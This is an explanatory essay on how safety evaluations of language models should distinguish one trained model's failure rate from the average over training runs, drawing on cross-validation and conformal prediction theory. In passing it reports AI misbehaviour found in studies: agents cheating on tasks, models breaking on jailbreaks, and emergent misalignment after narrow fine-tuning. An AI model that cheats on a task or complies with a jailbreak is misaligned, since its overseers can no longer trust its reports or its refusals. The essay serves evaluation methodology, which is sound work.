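# Conditional and marginal generalization error in claims that safety training generalizes to deployment

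## Two meanings of "safety training generalizes"

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, keep answering harmless ones, and generally behave as its developers intend. Developers can train and test the model only on the examples they have, but users will send it many inputs that nobody anticipated. Safety training generalizes if the good behaviour carries over to those new inputs. Statisticians have long studied the same problem in simpler settings, such as predicting a disease from a blood test. They usually measure success by the generalization error, which is the rate of mistakes on new data.

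That name covers two different failure rates. The *conditional error* is the failure rate of a single finished model, conditional on the training that actually took place. The *marginal error* is the average failure rate over all the models that the training method could have produced. The two can differ because training involves chance at several points, so a developer who repeats the same method gets a somewhat different model each time.

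Both kinds of claim are common in safety work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's rate of harmless responses to single messages was slightly lower than that of Claude Opus 5, the model it upgrades. This claim is about one finished model. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) instead reports one safety score for each variant of training, averaged over three random seeds and two automated evaluators, with 72 test tasks each time. This score describes a training method and may not match the score of any single model trained with it.

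Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on both meanings. In it, the company argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (behaviour or aims at odds with what the developer intended) that it has failed to notice. One supporting claim is about how likely the specific training processes were to produce such a model, so a reader checking it would want to know what those processes tend to produce. Another appeals to the company's assessment of the models themselves, for which the reader would want to know what the tests found on these particular models.

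### How a model comes about

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. In *pretraining*, a developer starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model is good at predicting how passages from an enormous collection of text continue. The resulting *base model* can write fluently but has not been specifically trained in what to refuse. In *safety fine-tuning*, the developer then trains the same weights further on a much smaller set of examples chosen to instil safe behaviour.

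In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with small base models, each trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained these models first to imitate sample responses, including some from three safety datasets, and then to favour the preferred one of two responses. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a stage directly after pretraining, called midtraining, which used 600 million tokens. Half of these came from documents written to shape what the model would learn from later stages.

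A *checkpoint* is the saved weights of a model at one point in its training. Developers save many checkpoints and usually release a late one. A model's safety can change from one training stage to the next, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found across the checkpoints of one open model, OLMo 3. The way people run a model can also affect its safety, so the same paper compared another open model, Qwen3, with its "thinking" mode on and off, using the same weights. "This model" therefore has to refer to one checkpoint run in one way.

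The *training procedure* is the fixed recipe: the data sources, the algorithm, the settings, the order of the stages and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to release. A *training run*, written T, is one execution of the recipe. The recipe leaves some things to chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A computer generates this randomness from a number called the *seed*, so changing only the seed gives another run of the same procedure. In the experiments of Chang, Kuo and colleagues, the pretraining seed set both the starting weights and the data order, while the fine-tuning seed set only the order of the examples. Small irregularities in the hardware add some randomness that no seed controls, and the data may be one of many samples the developer could have collected. T includes all of these sources of variation, though researchers may reasonably disagree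 about how much can vary before the procedure counts as a different one.

The *deployment distribution*, written Q, is the mix of inputs and situations that a model encounters in use, including how often each kind occurs. A coding assistant and a homework helper may share the same weights but have very different Qs, and so different failure rates. O'Brien and colleagues measured this effect in models they had trained on harmful advice about money, medicine and extreme sports. One group of these models gave harmful answers at a rate of 0.49 on new questions from the same three fields. On six other tests, which covered such things as the models' stated goals and their willingness to help with forbidden requests, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0.41. Neither number is the models' failure rate in general, because a failure rate is always relative to some Q, even when Q isn't stated.

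### What counts as a failure

The simplest way to score a response is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 if the response fails and 0 if it does not. The average of this loss over many responses is the share that failed, so the error measured this way is the same as the failure rate.

Someone still has to decide which responses are scored 1. Compliance with a harmful request is the obvious case, but if it were the only one, a model that refused everything would have a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index on which a model does well by both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, the natural unit is a whole task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on released models, includes the share of task attempts in which an agent cheated, averaged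 over 25 scenarios. Most large tests use another model to label the responses, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* warns that absolute rates from different automated judges are not interchangeable.

The 0–1 loss is crude because it treats a mildly rude answer and a usable weapon recipe the same. The definitions below also work with a loss that ranges from 0 to 1 by severity, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with only 0 and 1.

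### The two definitions

Take one training run T and the model that came out of it. Draw an input x from Q, let the model produce a response r, and score the response with the loss L. The conditional error is the expected loss, with T held fixed:

Err_T(Q) = E[ L(x, r) | T ]

The expectation E averages over the inputs in Q and over the responses, since a model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. It does not average over training. The marginal error takes that further step and averages the conditional error over the runs of the procedure:

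Err(Q) = E_T[ Err_T(Q) ]

The notation comes from a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman write Err_T for the error of the model fitted to one specific training set, and Err for its expectation over everything random, including the training set. In a simulation, they drew 100 training sets of 50 observations each, fitted a series of models to each set and plotted error against model complexity. The 100 curves of conditional error scatter around their average, which estimates the marginal error.

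Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) point out in *Cross-validation* that the conditional error is a random quantity, because it depends on the training data. Before a training run, a developer can know at most how likely the various values of Err_T(Q) are. After the run, Err_T(Q) is a fixed but unknown number. The marginal error is a constant of the procedure, given Q, and doesn't change from run to run. Bates and colleagues add that the conditional error is of most interest to someone who deploys a specific model, while the marginal error may interest a researcher who compares ways of fitting models. They also show that cross-validation, which estimates error by repeatedly refitting a model on parts of the training data, tracks the marginal error better than the conditional error.

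Two changes adapt the textbook definitions to language models. In the textbook, T is only a training set, whereas here it covers every chance event in the run. The textbook also draws the new data from the same population as the training data, but here they come from Q, which can differ from that population. The University of Toronto course notes *Some notes on bias-variance trade-off* (2010) caution that neither error can account for changes in the underlying structure of the data. Safety training almost always faces such changes, because people use models in ways that the training examples did not cover. Err_T(Q) and Err(Q) are well defined even when Q looks nothing like the training data, but a test on prompts that resemble the training data then estimates the error for a different Q.

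### Two procedures with the same marginal error

In an invented example, two training procedures have the same marginal error but very different conditional errors. Under procedure A, every run yields a model that fails on 1% of inputs from Q. Under procedure B, 99 runs in 100 yield a model that never fails, and the remaining run yields a model that always fails. The marginal error of A is 1%, and that of B is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, which is also 1%.

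| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional error | 1% in every run | 0% in 99 runs of 100, 100% in the other |
| Marginal error | 1% | 1% |
| Failures when one model answers 1,000 prompts | about 10, usually 4 to 17 | none, or (one time in 100) all 1,000 |
| Failures when 1,000 models from separate runs answer one prompt each | about 10, usually 4 to 17 | about 10, usually 4 to 17 |

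Suppose a tester has a single model, draws 1,000 prompts from Q and collects one response to each. If the model came from procedure A, she will find about ten failures. The probability that she finds none is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. With exactly ten failures, a 95% Wilson interval (a standard margin of error for proportions, which *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* also uses) runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. This interval contains her model's conditional error. It also contains the marginal error, but only because every run of A has the same error.

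If the model came from procedure B, she will very likely find no failures and report an interval from 0 to 0.4%. That interval contains her model's true failure rate, which is 0, but not the procedure's marginal error, which is 1%. One tester in a hundred will instead see 1,000 failures and report an interval from 99.6% to 100%, which also contains her model's failure rate but not the marginal error. So no tester with a single model from B ever reports an interval that contains the marginal error. More prompts do not help, because even 100,000 would only narrow the interval around 0 or 100%.

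The design in the bottom row of the table has the opposite weakness. A researcher who trains 1,000 models and sends one prompt to each gets a good estimate of the marginal error under either procedure. But she cannot tell A from B, because with one response per model, the failures look the same whether they come from many slightly faulty models or a few very faulty ones. To tell them apart, she needs several models and several prompts per model.

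What distinguishes A from B is the *between-run variance*, the degree to which the conditional error differs from one run to another. For a loss of 0 or 1, the total variance of a single response splits exactly into a part within runs and a part between them:

Var(L) = E_T[ Err_T(Q) × (1 − Err_T(Q)) ] + Var_T( Err_T(Q) )

Both procedures have a total variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, all of it within runs under A and between runs under B. The marginal error is the same for both, so it doesn't show how the variance is split.

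Real procedures fall somewhere between these extremes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found both kinds of randomness, between repeated responses from one model and between models fine-tuned with different seeds. It concludes that researchers need multiple runs despite the cost, and asks reviewers to weigh single runs of five different models against five runs of one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports something closer to procedure B. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Only two of 12 open models showed the effect consistently across seeds. In the other ten, it was either absent or varied between runs. The resemblance to B is loose, because this was not safety training and the misbehaving models did not fail on every input,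 but the results show that the seed can affect whether a whole pattern of bad behaviour appears.

Researchers often switch between the two errors without saying so. Chang and colleagues observe that benchmarks of jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's refusals) test one checkpoint, but people treat the result as a property of the pretraining data and safety training. They are reading a conditional result as a marginal one. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, models with the same data and safety training but separate pretraining runs were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks.

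### What one error implies about the other

Knowledge of the marginal error does put a limit on how common bad runs can be. Markov's inequality, an elementary result about averages, applies to any quantity that is never negative. For the conditional error and any threshold a above zero it gives:

P( Err_T(Q) ≥ a ) ≤ Err(Q) / a

With a marginal error of 1% and a threshold of 10%, the right-hand side is one tenth, so at most one run in ten can have a conditional error of 10% or more. If more than a tenth of the runs failed on at least 10% of inputs, those runs alone would push the average above 1%. By the same reasoning, at most one run in 50 can fail on at least half of inputs, and at most one in 100 can fail on all of them.

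These limits are loose for most procedures we are likely to encounter, but no tighter ones follow from the marginal error alone. Procedure B reaches the limit for a threshold of 100%. A procedure reaches the limit for a threshold of 10% if one run in ten produces a model that fails on exactly 10% of inputs and the other runs produce models that never fail. A developer who knows only that her procedure has a marginal error of 1% therefore has to allow for a chance of up to one in ten that the next model she trains will fail on at least 10% of its inputs. For thresholds below 1%, the inequality gives no information, because it allows every run to exceed the threshold.

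The inference from conditional to marginal error is much weaker. Suppose a developer knows that one model's conditional error is exactly 0. The model could still have come from a procedure in which 95% of training runs produce models that always fail and 5% produce models that never fail. That procedure has a marginal error of 95% but produces a flawless model one time in 20. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a single flawless model rules out only marginal errors above 95%. Without further assumptions, the developer would need 299 independently trained models, all flawless, to conclude with the same confidence that the marginal error is below 1%.

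In practice, people also assume that runs of the same training procedure differ little. This may well be true of a given procedure, and if it is, one model can represent the rest. But a single run provides no evidence about how much runs differ, so support for the assumption has to come from elsewhere.

### Quantities that resemble the two errors

A single model's failure rate on a finite test set is an estimate, most directly of the conditional error, Err_T(Q). It differs from Err_T(Q) because the prompts and responses are a random sample, and an interval can express that uncertainty. It may also differ because the test prompts come from a distribution other than Q, which the interval doesn't account for.

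A model's error on a single input is narrower still. For a fixed prompt x, the model has some probability of failing, and one response shows only whether it failed that time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) illustrates this by comparing one-response testing with repeated sampling. With one response per prompt, several models had no observed failure on a large majority of prompts, which makes them look robust. Yet a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in 20 will pass a single trial 19 times in 20. The average over many prompts is still a sound estimate of the conditional error, even with one response each, but such a test cannot show that any individual prompt is safe.

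One can also hold the input fixed and average over training. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe fixing a query point, repeatedly drawing a training set and training a model on it, and averaging the models' losses at that point. Averaging the result over inputs gives the marginal error, as before, but with the two averages taken in the opposite order.

Worst-case error is a maximum over inputs, whereas Err_T(Q) and Err(Q) are averages that weight each input by how often it occurs in Q. If some jailbreak always works but makes up one input in a million, it adds only one millionth to the conditional error, yet an attacker who knows about it can send it every time. Tests with adversarial prompts come closer to measuring worst-case error, but most of them still report an average over some collection of attacks. For example, Gray Swan reports the chance that a model's safeguards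 break within one attempt, which was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the test on chemical weapons. If successive attempts were independent, which they may not be, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 76%. The conditional error of the worst *run* is a separate maximum, taken over runs instead of inputs. It is 1% for procedure A and 100% for procedure B.

People also use "generalizes" to mean that a model does about as well on new data as on its training data, so the gap between training error and test error is small. Training error is usually lower because the model was fitted to the same examples it is scored on. Hastie and colleagues call this gap "optimism", though strictly they define it for new outcomes at the old inputs. A model can have a small gap and still behave badly. If it complies with 30% of the harmful requests in its training set and 30% of new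 ones, the gap is zero, and its safety training has generalized perfectly in this sense.

Sources use the names for these quantities inconsistently. *Models assessment and selection* (2005), a set of University of Toronto slides for a course on the textbook by Hastie and colleagues, uses "test error" and "generalization error" for the marginal quantity. The 2010 notes from the same university use both names for the conditional quantity and call the marginal one the expected error. The textbook's second edition came out between the two, and its preface calls the first edition's treatment of error rates "sloppy" because it had not clearly separated the conditional and marginal quantities. *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors*, a more recent set of lecture notes, says that some writers use "test error" for the expected error, some use it for the error on one specific test set, and some make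 no distinction. The same notes define a "conditional generalization error" that is conditional on the input x rather than on the training set, and that averages over training sets.

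## Which error each kind of test estimates

Machine learning papers often contain sentences like "logistic regression performs well on this problem". Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, observe that such a sentence is about a method, while the evidence for it usually comes from one fitted model scored on held-out data. They argue that how well the method performs and how well the model performs are separate questions, and that the first can be impossible to answer even where the second is easy. A test that varies only the prompts estimates the error of one model, while a test that also varies the training estimates the error of the training procedure.

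### Fresh prompts on one finished model

The most common safety test runs a finished model on prompts that were not used in its training and counts the failures. If the prompts are a random sample from Q, the share of failures is an unbiased estimate of the conditional error. With m prompts and a failure rate p, its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is √(p(1 − p)/m). For 10,000 prompts and a failure rate of 2%, that is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 2.3%.

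This error bar includes only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Its formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, so it would overstate the precision of a result from 10,000 variations on 50 templates.

The same number is also an unbiased estimate of the marginal error, since the conditional error equals the marginal error on average over runs. But the usual error bar is too small for the marginal error, as Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) explain in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*. All the test results come from one trained model, so if that model is worse than average, every result is more likely to be a failure. The results are therefore correlated when training is treated as random, but the usual formula is for independent results. In a simulation with ten independent training sets, each with its own test set, Bengio and Grandvalet found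 that the formula badly understated the variance of the average error, even with several hundred examples per set.

A fresh test set estimates the conditional error of the model tested, which may not be the model users get. Bates and colleagues distinguish two ways of using data split into a training part and a test part. If an analyst fits a model on the training part, tests it on the rest and then deploys it, she has an unbiased estimate of that model's error. If she instead refits the model on all the data before deployment, she has tested a different model from the one she deploys. Similarly, if a developer tests a checkpoint, adds the prompts it failed on to the training data and trains again, her test result applies to the earlier checkpoint.

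### Several runs of one procedure

To estimate the marginal error well, a researcher carries out several runs, tests each resulting model and averages the failure rates. Suppose there are R runs and each model answers m new prompts. Write σ_B for the between-run standard deviation (the square root of the between-run variance) and σ_W² for the average variance of a single response within a run. The standard error of the average is then

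SE = √( σ_B²/R + σ_W²/(R × m) )

R × m is the total number of prompts. If that total is fixed, adding runs shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

In an invented example, a test can use 10,000 prompts in total, the marginal error is 2%, and the standard deviation between runs is 1 percentage point. If the runs' conditional errors are roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of them would be between 1% and 3%. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for three ways of allocating the prompts.

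| Design | Conditional error of each model | Marginal error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 10,000 prompts | 0.14 | 1.01 |
| 5 runs, 2,000 prompts each | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 50 runs, 200 prompts each | 0.99 | 0.20 |

With one run, the test estimates the model's error seven times as precisely as the procedure's marginal error. Even a million prompts would hardly improve the marginal estimate, because its standard error cannot fall below 1 point with only one run. Five runs cut that standard error by more than half but give a less precise estimate for each model. Fifty runs give a good estimate of the marginal error but a poor one of any individual model's error. In practice, the cost of training usually determines the number of runs, since another run of a large model costs far more than another few thousand prompts.

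These figures assume that each run uses new prompts. If all five models answer the same 2,000 prompts, an unusually hard set raises all five failure rates, and averaging over runs does not remove the effect. In the extreme case, where the models all find the same prompts hard, the prompts contribute 0.31 points to the standard error of the average instead of 0.14, which raises the standard error for the marginal error from 0.47 to about 0.55. The figures for the individual models do not change.

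Shared prompts do make it easier to see how the models differ, because a hard prompt is hard for all of them and its difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. They also make sense when prompts take a lot of work to write and responses take little to generate. All five models can then answer all 10,000 prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.14 for each model and between 0.45 and 0.47 for the marginal error.

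### Why one run cannot show how much runs differ

The developer needs to know the between-run standard deviation to calculate any of the marginal figures in the table, but she can't estimate it from a test of one run. The failure rate she observes is the sum of the marginal error, her run's departure from it, and chance error from the sample of prompts. An observed rate of 2.0% could come from a procedure with a marginal error of 2% and runs that are all alike, or from one with a marginal error of 4% and runs that differ by several points, if hers was one of the better runs.

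Dividing her 10,000 prompts into five batches of 2,000 would not show her how much the failure rate varies between runs. The five batch failure rates would typically differ from their average by about 0.31 points, but only because the batches contain different prompts. If her run is unusually good, it is unusually good in all five batches, so comparing them cannot reveal this. The standard formula for sample variance also fails with only one run, because it divides by the number of runs minus one, which is zero.

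Estimating the between-run variance takes at least two runs, and five give only a rough estimate. The researcher calculates the variance of the observed failure rates and subtracts the part that the prompts alone would cause. If the conditional errors are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from five runs has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. This uncertainty also widens the interval for the marginal error. In the example with five runs, the 95% interval would typically extend about 1.3 points on either side of the average, compared with 0.9 if she knew the between-run variance in advance. The interval is for the procedure's average error, and the next model's error could easily fall outside it.

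The assumption of a normal distribution matters most when failures are concentrated in rare runs. Under procedure B, where one run in 100 is bad, five runs have a 95% chance of all being flawless. The researcher would then estimate both the marginal error and the between-run variance as zero, although the true marginal error is 1%.

### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation was designed for people who have too little data to set some aside for testing. The analyst divides the data into K equal parts, often ten, called folds. She fits a model on all the folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing once. The average of the K test errors is the cross-validation estimate. She then usually fits a final model on all the data and reports the estimate as its error, although none of the K test results came from that model.

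Bates and colleagues asked which error this estimate tracks. They write X for the inputs in the training data and Y for the responses, meaning the outcomes that the model learns to predict, and they distinguish three quantities:

- Err_XY is the error of the model fitted to the actual inputs and responses. It is the conditional error.
- Err_X is the average of Err_XY over all the responses that might have come with the same inputs.
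- Err is the average over both inputs and responses. It is the marginal error.

Their main proof is for ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The method chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between predictions and responses. The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the noise is normally distributed with constant variance, and that the loss is squared error. Under these assumptions, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of Err_XY for given inputs X (Theorem 1). Among data sets with the same inputs, a high estimate is therefore no sign that the fitted model is worse than usual.

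The argument has three steps. First, the true error of the fitted model, Err_XY, depends only on how far its coefficients are from the true ones, so given the inputs, Err_XY is a function of the fitted coefficients alone.

The cross-validation estimate depends only on the inputs and the full model's residuals. Adding the same linear function of the inputs to every response changes each of the K refitted models by exactly that function, so their errors on the held-out folds stay the same. Subtracting the full model's predictions is one such change, and it turns the responses into the residuals. Cross-validation therefore gives the same estimate from the residuals as from the original responses.

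The last step is the classical result that, in linear models with normal noise, the fitted coefficients and the residuals are independent for given inputs. Err_XY depends on the coefficients and the estimate depends on the residuals, so Err_XY and the estimate are also independent.

Bates and colleagues illustrate the result with a second analyst who collects new responses for the same inputs and runs cross-validation on her own data. Her estimate is as informative about the first analyst's model as his own estimate is, even though she has never seen his responses. The result also implies that the cross-validation estimate has a smaller mean squared distance to Err_X than to Err_XY, and the gap between these distances equals the average variance of Err_XY given the inputs.

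Theorem 1 does not rule out a connection between the cross-validation estimate and Err_XY through the inputs, because some sets of inputs may lead to better models than others and cross-validation might detect that. Theorem 2 shows that, for normally distributed inputs, this effect becomes negligible as the number of observations n and the number of coefficients p grow together with n/p fixed above 1. The variance in Err_XY that comes from the responses then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the variance of Err_X shrinks in proportion to 1/n². For large n, Err_X is therefore almost the same as Err, and the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and Err_XY goes to zero. The estimate is still useful as an estimate of the marginal error, Err.

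The theorems do not cover other methods of fitting. In simulations with logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, Bates and colleagues found that the estimate was only weakly correlated with the conditional error, though more than with least squares. The correlation was also weak with regularization, which keeps coefficients small. If the number of coefficients stays fixed while the data grow, all three errors become so close that the distinction hardly matters. Language models are far from any of these settings, so the theorems cannot show how cross-validation would behave for them. But they show that refitting can leave an estimate unrelated to the final model's error, even in the simplest case.

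Testing a finished model on fresh prompts measures that model's conditional error. The theorems don't rule this out, because they concern estimates that reuse the training data or refit the model, and this test does neither.

### Error bars from cross-validation

The usual confidence interval from cross-validation can also miss both errors more often than it should. In one simulation, Bates and colleagues generated 90 observations with 1,000 features each, of which only four affected the outcome. They fitted a logistic regression and ran ten-fold cross-validation. The interval should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but it missed 31% of the time.

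The usual intervals missed too often because of correlation between the folds, not because of the choice of target. In a later experiment with nearly the same set-up, they missed the conditional error 28% of the time and the marginal error 30% of the time. Each observation is used to test one model and train the other nine, so the test errors are not independent. The usual formula does not account for this and, in the simulation, gave a variance 2.65 times too small. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss only 10% of the time.

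An obvious remedy would be to estimate the correlations and correct for them. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no correction based on a single round of cross-validation can be right on average for every distribution of the data. For n observations in folds of size m, the variance of the estimate is

Var = (1/n) σ² + ((m − 1)/n) ω + ((n − m)/n) γ

Here σ² is the variance of a single test error, ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. The analyst would have to estimate this sum from the errors.

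The average of her squared errors estimates σ² + μ², where μ is the unknown average error. The average product of two errors estimates ω + μ² if they come from the same fold and γ + μ² if they come from different folds. To get the right variance, she has to combine these three averages with the weights 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But μ² only cancels if the weights add up to 0, so no weighted combination works, and Bengio and Grandvalet show that more complicated formulas don't work either.

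This is closely related to the problem of the single run. One round of cross-validation produces only one average, and a single number has no spread. Repeating cross-validation with different folds does not help, because the data are the same. If the analyst had several independent training sets, each with its own test set, she would know that γ is zero. The condition on the third weight would then disappear, and an unbiased estimate would exist. The design with five runs and new prompts for each has the same structure.

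More computation can produce better intervals. The *nested cross-validation* of Bates and colleagues repeats cross-validation inside many random splits of the data and checks each estimate against the part left out. In the experiment where the usual intervals missed the conditional error 28% of the time, the new ones missed it 13% of the time. The method needed about 1,000 times as many model fits, which takes seconds for a small regression but would be impractical for a large language model. Its intervals are for the conditional error, which the researchers chose because they knew how to estimate the uncertainty for that target. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, instead construct intervals for the average performance over training sets. Two intervals labeled "cross-validation" can therefore have different estimands.

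### Classifiers and learning algorithms

The same distinction arises when researchers compare two methods. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, separates questions about classifiers (finished models that sort inputs into categories) from questions about the learning algorithms that produce them. He examined five statistical tests of whether one algorithm outperforms another. Two widely used tests often indicated a difference where there was none, and he advised against ever using them.

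Dietterich's recommendations depend on how many times the researcher can train. If each algorithm can run only once, he found only McNemar's test acceptable among the five. In this test, the researcher runs both models on the same examples and compares how often each one fails where the other succeeds. If each algorithm can run ten times, he preferred a test that repeats two-fold cross-validation five times, partly because it directly measures the variation due to the choice of training set. McNemar's test cannot measure that variation because it uses only one model from each algorithm. Similarly, a developer who compares two large language models after one training run each can establish that one is safer than the other on the tested distribution, but to credit the training procedure, she has to assume that other runs would have given a similar result.

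Luo and Barber show how hard it is to do without such assumptions. They consider an analyst who wants to certify that an algorithm, trained on n examples, has a marginal error below some threshold τ. She has N examples in total. She may run the algorithm as often as she likes, on any data she likes, but she cannot analyse how it works. She also wants to be wrong in at most a share α of cases where the error is actually τ or higher, whatever the algorithm and the data. For an algorithm whose true marginal error is zero, and leaving aside a correction that is small when N is large, the probability that she succeeds is at most

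α × ( 1/(1 − τ) )^(N/n)

provided that the worst possible model fails on every input. The ratio N/n is roughly the number of separate training sets that her data could fill. Suppose she has barely more data than one training run needs, accepts a 5% risk of a false certificate and only wants to show that the algorithm does better than a coin flip. Then τ is 0.5 and N/n is about 1, so even a perfect algorithm would earn the certificate at most 10% of the time.

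For a threshold of 1%, she would need about 298 times as much data as one run uses before the formula allows for certain success, which agrees with the earlier figure of 299 flawless models. A cleverer design could save little data, because Luo and Barber prove that training on separate batches and testing each model once is already close to the best possible approach.

Their limit applies to an average over training sets. It does not apply if the developer treats the data as fixed and varies only the seed, because she can then produce as many runs as she can pay for. The limit also disappears for algorithms so stable that removing one training example hardly changes the model's losses. All training sets then give models with nearly the same error, so a test of one model estimates both the conditional and the marginal error. But this requires the effect of a single example to shrink quickly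 as the training set grows. Luo and Barber find that moderate stability does not make the certificate moderately easier to obtain.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Some statistical methods come with a guarantee about their error rate, which can also be conditional or marginal. For example, *conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers, instead of a single one, that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is called coverage, and the error is the share of cases in which the set misses the right answer.

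The simplest version, split conformal prediction, starts with a finished model and a separate calibration set of, say, 99 examples. The analyst scores each example by how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction and takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new input, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the examples and the new input are independent draws from the same distribution, the coverage is at least 90% even for a bad model, though a bad model's prediction sets will be large and uninformative.

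This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over both the new input and the calibration sets the analyst could have drawn. But she has only one calibration set, and the coverage she gets in use depends on it. Statisticians call the coverage given that set *training-conditional coverage*, even when, as here, the data are used for calibration and the model is fixed.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the exact distribution of this coverage when no two scores are equal. The coverage is the true share of scores below the threshold, which is the 90th smallest of 99 random calibration scores. This share follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, by a standard result on ranked random numbers. Its mean is the guaranteed 90%, and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a coverage below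 90%, and about 6% give a coverage below 85%. With 999 calibration examples, the standard deviation falls to just under 1 point.

The same arithmetic applies to a safety filter. Suppose a developer uses the rule above to set a filter's threshold so that it blocks 90 of 99 harmful requests. On average over such sets of requests, the filter will block 90% of new harmful requests from the same distribution. But about one in 17 developers who follow this rule will end up with a filter that blocks fewer than 85%.

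The developer can also ask for a guarantee about her own filter. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to get one by aiming for somewhat higher coverage than she needs. If she takes the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, the coverage will be at least 90% for more than 97% of calibration sets. The filter will then also block more harmless requests. Her own calibration set could still give coverage below 90%, but she can choose how large this risk is.

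This works because the model is finished before calibration begins. For a fixed model, the scores of new examples are independent, so a large enough calibration set reliably estimates their distribution. Split conformal prediction shares this property with testing a finished model on fresh prompts.

*Full conformal prediction* uses all the data for training. For each possible answer to a new input, it adds that input and answer to the training data, refits the model and checks whether the new example looks unusual compared with the others. This makes better use of the data and has the same marginal guarantee, as long as the algorithm ignores the order of the examples. But Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, prove that it has no training-conditional guarantee without further assumptions. For any distribution in which no single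 input has positive probability, they construct an algorithm with coverage close to zero for a share of training sets that approaches α as the data grow. At the 90% level, about one training set in ten would then give prediction sets that almost always miss the correct answer, while coverage near 100% for the other nine can keep the average at 90%.

Their algorithm is designed to fail. It assigns each input a number on a clock face and adds up the numbers for all the examples, going around the clock as needed. For some totals, the model makes absurd predictions for every new input but sensible ones for most of the training examples. The prediction sets are then narrow, because the errors on the training examples look small, and in the wrong place, because the new predictions are absurd. No one would use such an algorithm, but it shows that the marginal guarantee alone cannot rule out a pattern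 like that of procedure B.

Less contrived algorithms can have a similar problem. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, point to earlier simulations in which full conformal prediction fell short of the training-conditional guarantee even with linear regression, when there were about as many coefficients as observations. They prove that the guarantee holds, at least approximately, if the model's predictions hardly change when many training examples are removed or replaced. Some simple methods are known to be stable in this way, but stability is difficult to prove for most modern algorithms, and Liang and Barber cite a result that no assumption-free test can certify it much better than chance.

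## What counts as another run of the same training

A developer who wants to estimate a marginal error must decide which parts of the training to repeat. She could start again from pretraining, or keep her base model and repeat only the safety fine-tuning. She could collect new safety data, or reuse the old examples in a different order. Each choice gives a different set of runs to average over, so the marginal error is undefined until she specifies what can change from run to run.

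### What a new run can change

Chance can enter the training of a language model on at least six levels.

| Level | What a new run changes |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Which documents end up in the collection |
| Pretraining run | The starting weights and the order of the documents |
| Safety data | The examples that people or models write for safety fine-tuning |
| Order of the safety examples | Only the sequence in which the model sees them |
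| Sampled responses | What the model writes, and gets scored on, during reinforcement learning |
| Hardware noise | Tiny rounding differences in the calculations, at every stage |

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train two models against each other. The attacker writes prompts meant to elicit unsafe responses, and the defender learns to respond safely. The defender writes four responses to each prompt, and a judge model scores them. The run therefore generates much of its own training data. One unusual response early on changes the weights slightly, which changes the later responses and, in this set-up, the later prompts too. Redrawing the responses would thus also change the rest of the training data.

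The levels are nested, because every fine-tuning run starts from some base model. Write B for the base model. If the developer keeps B and repeats only the fine-tuning, her results average to

Err_B(Q) = E[ Err_T(Q) | B ]

If she also repeats the pretraining, she averages over base models as well, and gets Err(Q) = E_B[ Err_B(Q) ]. The between-run variance splits in the same way:

Var_T( Err_T(Q) ) = Var_B( Err_B(Q) ) + E_B[ Var( Err_T(Q) | B ) ]

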